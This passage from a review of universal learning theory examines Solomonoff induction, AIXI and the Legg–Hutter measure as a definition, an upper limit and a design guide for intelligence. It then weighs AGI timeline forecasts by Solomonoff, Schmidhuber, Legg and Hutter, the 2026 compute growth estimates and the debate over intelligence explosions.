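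Step 1 is sound for a network that reaches the lowest possible loss. Grau-Moya and his co-authors, several of whom also worked on the later report, admit that the conclusion then follows "tautologically" from an unrealistic assumption. Step 2 is weaker because a finite collection of human text, unlike Solomonoff's prior, does not give weight to every computable process. If a process had no weight in training, the theory provides no error bound for it, and any success must come from the network's design. Step 3 relies on proofs about agents that learn from the results of their own actions, whereas a language model learns mostly from records of what people did.

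The absence of a theoretical obstacle is also weak evidence that an approach will succeed. In theory, Levin search can solve any problem whose solution is easy to check, but in practice it is useless for finding programs longer than a few dozen bits. The case for scaling up current models rests mainly on how much they have improved so far. The universal theories support it only in that they give no known limit short of AIXI at which the improvement must stop.

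### As a definition of intelligence

People who build AI could use universal learning theories as a definition of intelligence, as an upper limit on it, or as a guide to design. A definition must specify which tasks count. The Legg–Hutter score includes all computable tasks, and most of its critics object to that choice.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general learner. If all possible worlds are equally likely, no learner does better than any other on average. For example, if every string of eleven bits has the same probability, a 0 and a 1 are equally likely after ten 0s, so noticing the pattern doesn't help a predictor.

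The conclusion of the no-free-lunch theorems depends on all worlds being equally likely, and Lattimore and Hutter replied in 2011 that they need not be. The universal prior gives patterned strings more weight than patternless ones, so under it a learner that looks for patterns does better on average. But this reply works only for someone who already expects a patterned world, and the choice of reference machine determines which patterns to expect.

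In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, every finite system must specialise to some extent. But he considered a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that brains and large AI models approximately meet this definition.

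LeCun replied that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and supported his use of the word with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries one bit, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions that assign yes or no to every possible input. Specifying all the connections in a brain takes at most about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of those functions, a tiny fraction. He added that a person with unlimited pen and paper can carry out any computation, but does most of them extremely inefficiently.

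His count is correct, but by that standard every possible machine is specialised. Nearly all of the missing functions are patternless, and the only way to describe one is a table with 2^1,000,000 entries. Even Solomonoff's learner could not predict such a function until it had seen most of the table. The count therefore does not show that people are specialised among the functions that have a pattern. LeCun's point about efficiency is stronger, since a person who needs a century to work out a chess move cannot play chess in practice.

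Hassabis's definition is also too strict if taken literally. A system that can run any program cannot necessarily discover that program from data. Putnam's construction shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, however much time and memory it has. If brains and AI models are computable, none can learn everything computable without help. Generality is then a matter of degree, and both men could accept that people are more general than chess programs and less general than AIXI.

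François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from earlier ones. He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a designer can produce any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A high score may therefore reflect the designer's work.

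Chollet's objection succeeds against the Legg–Hutter score as it stands, because built-in knowledge of the simplest environments raises the score a great deal and is not penalized. A finite table of AIXI's first few actions could score nearly as high as AIXI without learning anything. A defender can point out that the score already rewards fast learning, because an agent loses reward while it learns. Built-in knowledge of one complicated task also adds almost nothing, since a task that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^−30. Chollet's own formula measures built-in knowledge and task difficulty by the lengths of programs, so it too is incomputable and depends on a reference machine.

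Chollet also holds that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that the range relevant to AI is the human one. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could limit the score to tasks of current and future human interest. They note that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, while giving them less weight would be a milder change. Choosing a reference machine on which human tasks have short programs would do this. The reply keeps the mathematics but accepts much of Chollet's point, because someone then has to decide which tasks are of human interest. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally, only to give their broader notion of intelligence a formal basis.

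### As an upper limit

No agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior than AIXI does, so its performance is a useful ceiling even if nobody can build an agent that reaches it. The ceiling applies to the average over that prior, not to each task separately. Genewein and colleagues point out that a large transformer may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is certain to win only as the set grows towards all computable tasks. A fair comparison would also have to give AIXI the transformer's training data, which includes much of the internet, because a new AIXI starts with no data.

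Researchers can establish that one model is better than another, but not how far either is from the limit, because Solomonoff's error bound depends on the complexity of the true law, which no program can calculate.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has spent decades building a reasoning system called NARS, thinks such a limit concerns the wrong problem. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system in this position has finite memory, must respond in real time and must accept tasks its designer did not foresee. Much of its work is deciding what to remember, which question to work on next and when to stop thinking. AIXI makes none of these decisions, since it remembers everything and finishes every calculation before it acts. Wang therefore objects that unlimited resources remove the need for intelligence rather than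 idealise it.

The objection is only half right about knowledge, because AIXI starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment and has to decide what is worth finding out. It is right about resources. Defenders can cite AIXItl, but it tries every program within its limits instead of selecting which computations to run. They can also cite algorithms that approach AIXI as computing power grows, which show that AIXI is the end of a continuous scale but not which algorithm is best for a given computer. So far, the theory describes the ideal agent much better than it describes how to approximate it. Genewein and colleagues list it as an open question how to predict the quality of an approximation from its computing budget.

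### As a guide to design

The universal theories have contributed least as a guide to design. Genewein and colleagues write that modern AI is arguably not driven mainly by universal AI theory, and they compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself for building a modern combustion engine. The comparison may be too generous to the theory, because engineers can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures and measure how far their engine falls short, but they have no such figure for a language model.

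The theory implies that designers should focus on learning good descriptions of solutions, though it doesn't explain how to learn them. Levin search takes twice as long for every bit added to a solution's description, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* points out that experience can shorten that description. If a piece of code appears often in past solutions, giving it a short name makes every later solution that uses it easier to find. Schmidhuber's solver for the Towers of Hanoi gained its speed in a similar way. Shortening a description by 20 bits cuts the search time by a factor of about a million, while making the solution run twice as fast only halves it.

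Grau-Moya and colleagues make a more specific proposal, which is to mix the output of random programs into the training data for large models. The bound in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives a reason why this might help with rare tasks. An engineer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the extra data and one without. Neither paper reports such a comparison for a large language model.

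## What the theories say about when advanced AI will arrive

No theorem about universal learners mentions a year. Several of the theorists have still forecast when machines will overtake people, and their theories can seem to support a forecast through an argument with three premises:

1. An ideal learner far more capable than any human is well defined.
2. Systems that people can build will approach this ideal as they get more computing power.
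3. Computing power and the methods that use it improve at a known rate.

If all three are true, it seems that one could calculate roughly when machines will overtake people.

Only the third premise involves time, and it is about chips, budgets and engineering. The first gives an upper limit, but not how far below it humans are. AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but nobody can calculate a human's score to compare with it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubts that people already achieve their goals nearly as well as possible, but says he cannot rule it out.

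The second premise doesn't specify how much intelligence a given increase in computing produces. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approach AIXI as their computing power grows, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. With computing power growing tenfold every year, for example, an exhaustive search would take nearly 300 years to go from 40-bit to 1,000-bit programs, even if physics allowed such growth. Practical AI progresses much faster by using heuristics, but the theory doesn't predict how fast.

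Universal learning theory does not provide the amount of computing an advanced AI would require, which is needed to calculate when one will arrive. If available computing grows tenfold every year, a system that needs a million times today's amount is six years away, and one that needs a trillion times today's amount is twelve years away.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed the milestones he expected. The first still to come was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought would take 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. Within another five or ten years, machines would be able to improve themselves and read almost any English text. A few years later, a machine would solve problems about as well as a person in several fields, such as mathematics and science. Further milestones were a machine as capable as the whole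 computer science community and one many times more capable.

He modelled the last steps with two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and equivalent machines, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = R · *x*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = A · *c*.

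The first equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A to 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = A(*c*² − 1)/2 + R.

Because growth depends on the square of the community's size, *c* becomes infinite after a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity instead of staying constant as it does in exponential growth. The table uses Solomonoff's equations with R = 0.1, which means spending each year a tenth of the initial cost of a full artificial community.

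| Years from the start | Size of the community | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 |
| 11.0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. His projection would therefore start in about 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then would lead to what he called the "infinity point" 11 years later, in about 2036. Spending ten times as much would shorten the wait to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to 21.5 years.

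He thought the community would probably grow a hundredfold, but he didn't expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations no longer hold. In afterthoughts, he added that a brain-sized machine might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed, but that the artificial community might need far fewer of them, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas better than separate people can.

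Solomonoff assumed that computing per dollar would improve 1.19 times a year, which was too cautious. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run rate at about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the growth in Solomonoff's equations would start in about 2002 and reach infinity in about 2008. This did not happen, because cheaper hardware was not enough. The growth can start only once someone has a program that does research as well as a person, and the equations cannot predict when that will be.

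As of October 2026, Solomonoff's milestones have not arrived in the order he gave. Language models can read almost any English text, but nobody has the general theory of problem solving he described, which was to include methods for running it on real computers. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among recent work by AI systems, so machines now do some of the research he expected from his human-level machine. Solomonoff had allowed that something superficially like that machine might arrive without a general theory. It is too early to judge his date of 2036.

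### Schmidhuber's converging history

Schmidhuber based his forecast on the history of computing, in which the gaps between major breakthroughs seemed to halve each time. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer from the 1830s, the work of Gödel, Turing and Zuse from 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web from 1990. The gaps are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century. If they keep halving, the next radical change should come in about 2015, and the series should converge in about 2040 at what he calls the Omega point.

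Schmidhuber (2006) extended the pattern to 40,000 years of human history in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He counted back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent. He added the last entry in this selection, as a question, in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007).

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate year | Events |
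|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, printing in Europe, the Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | The Enlightenment and early steam engines |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Many computers with more raw power than a brain |
| ⅛ | 2030 | Practical Gödel machines that improve themselves without end? |

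The pattern is easier to find than it looks. If each interval is half as long as the one before, margins of 10 per cent on either side of the pattern's dates cover 29 per cent of history. If a historian can name seven important events for each interval, at least one will fall within the margin by chance 91 per cent of the time. Some of Schmidhuber's events also fall outside the margin. The Mongol Empire was at its largest in about 1279 and the Reformation began in 1517, and both dates are nearly 20 per cent off.

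Schmidhuber himself gives two reasons for doubt. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the Omega point, so he may have picked events that suit this wish. People may also remember history in a way that always produces such a pattern, giving the last century as much space as the two centuries before it, and so on back in time. He imagines a historian in 1525 who notes the printing press in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years later. By the same reasoning, that historian would have expected history to converge in about 1540.

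He similarly criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose lists of accelerating breakthroughs came from historians who all lived at the same time. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also cites a critique by Theodore Modis, who found that Kurzweil's case lacked scientific rigour.

In 2003 Schmidhuber was confident that the upheaval of 2015, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and a search like that of a Gödel machine. Deep neural networks transformed AI in the 2010s, but engineers trained them by gradual adjustment, without searching for proofs. He had also backed neural networks with memory as the more practical approach, and they fared better. In 2007 he predicted that by 2031 fairly general but not universal systems would outdo most people in many fields of commercial interest. He called this forecast trivial because so many experts agreed with it, and it has held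 up well so far.

Hardware has improved more slowly than Schmidhuber expected. He assumed a thousandfold gain every decade, but growth of 1.5 times a year gives a factor of 58. Over the 25 years to 2031, the slower rate gives a factor of about 25,000, while he predicted at least a million. Schmidhuber (2012) updated the assumed gain to between 100 and 1,000 times per decade for the same money, and kept both the pattern and the doubt about memory.

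In a commentary accompanying the update, the AI researcher Aaron Sloman saw no reason to think that Schmidhuber's methods would close the gap between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers. He would not accept a forecast that machines would surpass people within decades until a machine matched work that people admire in an outstanding student. AI systems now meet that demand in mathematics, but their success does not support Schmidhuber's pattern of dates, which someone could have drawn up without knowing anything about AI.

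### Legg's even odds and Hutter's century

Shane Legg has long put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates the forecast to 2009, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* dates it to a post on his blog at the end of 2011. He repeated it in December 2025, by then describing the target as "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI, which would also cover achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

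Legg has said that he formed his view in 2001 after reading Kurzweil, because he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially. His date does not come from the mathematical measure of intelligence he helped invent, and his definition of minimal AGI refers to what people can do, not to a score over all computable environments. The deadline is still more than a year away, and because he gave even odds, his forecast would be hard to call wrong whatever happens. Legg also co-wrote the report by Genewein and colleagues, who see fairly broad agreement that the current approach needs additions, such as learning continuously after training, before it reaches human level.

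Hutter's forecast is more cautious. He wrote in 2012 that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity. He attributed the optimism of the time to a belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw computing power within 20 to 30 years and that software would soon follow. He put the brain's computing power at 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. A single Nvidia H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the hardware reached the lower end of that range early.

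Most of Hutter's paper is about what an intelligence explosion would consist of. He calls one popular argument "Solomonoff's law". If computing speed doubles after every two years of research and machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter points out that this is an explosion of speed and not necessarily of intelligence. If a simulated society and everything around it ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice only that the outside world had slowed down.

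An upper limit on intelligence might also rule out an explosion. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, a perfect player could not improve, however fast it became. In chess, nobody can compute perfect play, but programs can keep getting closer to it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily to a perfect score of 1. If intelligence is instead measured by 1/(1 − *I*), which ranks all players in the same order, it becomes infinite when the program reaches perfection. Whether progress looks like an explosion can therefore depend on the scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but he notes that a tiny advantage in Legg–Hutter score might decide which of two nearly perfect agents survives.

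Hutter assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis to simplify his analysis, but adds that his conclusions rarely depend on it. He expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict sense, but thinks computers are so far from physical limits that the world could change enormously before computers reach them.

### The growth estimate of 2026

Genewein and colleagues put numbers on the third premise. They estimate the growth of effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra machines, by multiplying three annual rates:

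- Computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times.
- Spending on computing hardware grows 2.5 times.
- The efficiency of algorithms grows 3 times.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the observed fourfold annual growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. The 3.75 also roughly agrees with an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists that estimate among its sources.

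Small changes to the factors matter a great deal over a decade.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue (rounded) | 10 | 10 billion |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year, as one study found | 22.5 | 33 trillion |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 3.4 million |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 | 58 |

Growth in spending is the factor most certain to end. If spending started at $100 billion a year and kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would exceed $950 trillion after ten years, several times the world's annual economic output. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if spending stops growing. They expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, so that work costing $1 billion today would cost under $1,000 in ten years.

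That last figure is about doing existing tasks more cheaply, and effective computing translates well into such savings. Researchers measure the efficiency of algorithms by how much less computing they need to match an earlier system. A common benchmark is AlexNet, a network that set a record for recognising images in 2012. If the computing needed to match AlexNet falls by two-thirds each year, doing what AlexNet did becomes cheaper, but this does not measure how much computing would produce an ability that no system has yet.

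Genewein and colleagues leave open how new abilities depend on computing. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, and computing grows tenfold a year, progress is linear. If ability rises in proportion to computing, progress is exponential. Under the best-known scaling law for language models, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times as much computing lowers prediction error by about 11 per cent. The law held over a wide range, but an 11 per cent reduction in error could mean a large or a small gain in what a model can do.

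More computing also needs other inputs to be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, and they consider it an open question how well AI-generated data can replace it. Larger models may use up some of the savings, and new chips still have to be manufactured. For these reasons, they do not use their growth rate to predict when advanced AI will arrive. They say AI might keep accelerating for years but might equally reach the limits of the current approach by 2030.

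### Whether growth can stay hyperbolic

If AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them, the rates themselves could rise, as in Solomonoff's equations. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued against it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main points are that ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold back a whole process, that physical resources run out, and that intelligence has often grown much more slowly than the computing behind it.

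Solomonoff's second equation assumes that doubling the power of computers always takes the same amount of research, but research may get harder as computers improve. If a tenfold gain in computing per dollar makes the next doubling take ten times as much work, his equations give exponential growth instead of reaching infinity. With his other numbers unchanged, the community would double about every five years. If the work rises less than tenfold, the equations still reach infinity, but later.

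Evidence on computer chips suggests that the increase in difficulty is well below that threshold. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the pace of improvement in chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each tenfold increase in density made the next doubling take only about 1.6 times as much work. This added difficulty alone would delay Solomonoff's infinity point but not prevent it.

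Thorstad's point about slow steps is stronger, because Solomonoff's equations leave out everything except researchers and computing. If AI systems did 90 per cent of the work on a new chip instantly, but the remaining 10 per cent was building and testing it at the old speed, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect experiments and manufacturing to slow self-improvement. They add that systems might change themselves faster than anyone can check whether the changes are improvements.

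*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes growth that reaches infinity in finite time from growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. It finds the first kind very difficult to achieve, given that feedback comes in separate rounds. For example, suppose that a round of improvement takes 24 months, the next 12, then 6, 3 and 1.5, but that no round can take less than a month because someone has to train and test a new model. After nearly four years, every round takes a month. If each round doubles the system's ability, that ability then grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year, which is extremely fast but never reaches infinity in finite time.

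The paper also argues that an intelligence explosion could end well below the highest possible intelligence, because there may be a ceiling on how capable a system can become with the available resources, or on how fast it can improve. Writers who assume that an explosion continues to the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting system as perfectly rational, may therefore overestimate its abilities. Such a system need not resemble AIXI.

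Toby Walsh, whose objections the *AGI Safety Literature Review* summarises, questions why human intelligence should be the threshold at which self-improvement takes off. Solomonoff's equations have no such threshold, because each machine adds to the community in proportion to its computing power. But if people are needed for some essential step, adding machines may help little until machines can do that step too. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when it will meet serious obstacles. They recommend measuring how much of the research AI systems do, which would reveal an acceleration earlier than any theory could.

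### What forecasters use in 2026

The main forecasts of 2026 do not rely on universal learning theory. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April. Its model extrapolates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, and estimates how much AI will speed up AI research. The task lengths come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The 80,000 Hours episode on timelines lists METR's measurements, Epoch AI's index of capabilities and the AI Futures model among its sources.

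Other forecasts are based on opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, and the site Metaculus combines its users' estimates. Some of these people may think of AIXI when they answer, but neither method depends on it, and the theory would not help them choose between dates.

Forecasters also change their dates for AGI in response to what new systems can do, while the theorems about universal learners stay the same. For example, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026, after rapid progress at the AI company Anthropic.

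### What three frames of a falling apple can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the ideal of a Bayesian learner to forecast what advanced AI could do, but not when it would arrive. In the 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might not prefer that theory to Newton's. If this is right, an advanced AI could skip many of the experiments that would otherwise slow it down.

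The story shows how much structure a message can reveal. Scientists on Earth receive a signal from unknown senders at one bit a second. After about five hours, they notice that the signal almost repeats from the 16,385th bit. They divide it into groups of 32 bits and find that the first group differs from the second in only seven bits and from the 513th in only six. They conclude that the signal is a picture with 512 points in each row, because neighbouring points in a picture tend to be alike. They also guess that the four bytes in each group stand for four colours.

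This part of the argument is sound, because ordinary data contain far more regularities than people usually notice. The quantity of data is not the problem, since three uncompressed frames from a small webcam hold about 22 million bits, many times the 160,000 bits that Hutter guessed would be enough to write down the known laws of physics.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, titotal replies that three frames of the apple give only one estimate of its acceleration. Showing whether the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame. The three frames also give no information about how gravity depends on mass or distance. Many laws fit the apple's three positions, including the rules of a computer simulation that moves pictures of apples.

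The difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is also much too small to see. Three frames from an ordinary webcam cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple released from rest falls about two centimetres. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes such predictions by less than one part in a billion, which for this fall is less than the width of an atom. One pixel covers about a millimetre.

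In Solomonoff's theory, if two laws give the same probability to everything the learner has seen, their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. If general relativity takes 100 bits more to write down than Newton's law, it starts out about 10^30 times less probable and remains so after three frames. An even shorter law, that things accelerate downwards at a fixed rate, is more probable than either. In one sense, Yudkowsky's claim is true but trivial, because an ideal learner considers every computable law before it sees the first frame.

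A defender can reply that the learner would look for one law to explain everything in the picture, including the light, the colours and the way grass bends under its own weight. Relativity might be the simplest theory of gravity that is consistent with the right theory of light. One commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* objects that titotal's simulations are much more complicated than real physics, so a learner that prefers simple laws would assign them low probability.

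This is the best case for Yudkowsky's claim, but it works only if the picture reveals the right theory of light in enough detail, and nobody has shown that three frames do. It also depends on a reference machine that makes relativity short to write down. Even if both conditions hold, the argument is about a learner that can consult every program. A real system would have to search for the theory with limited computing power, and neither the story nor Solomonoff's theorem establishes how long that would take.

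In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, titotal points out that physicists relied on evidence from a slow drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the Sun. Today's AI systems can read about both in their training data. To choose between untested theories, they would need new measurements, and someone would have to build the instruments and wait for the results.
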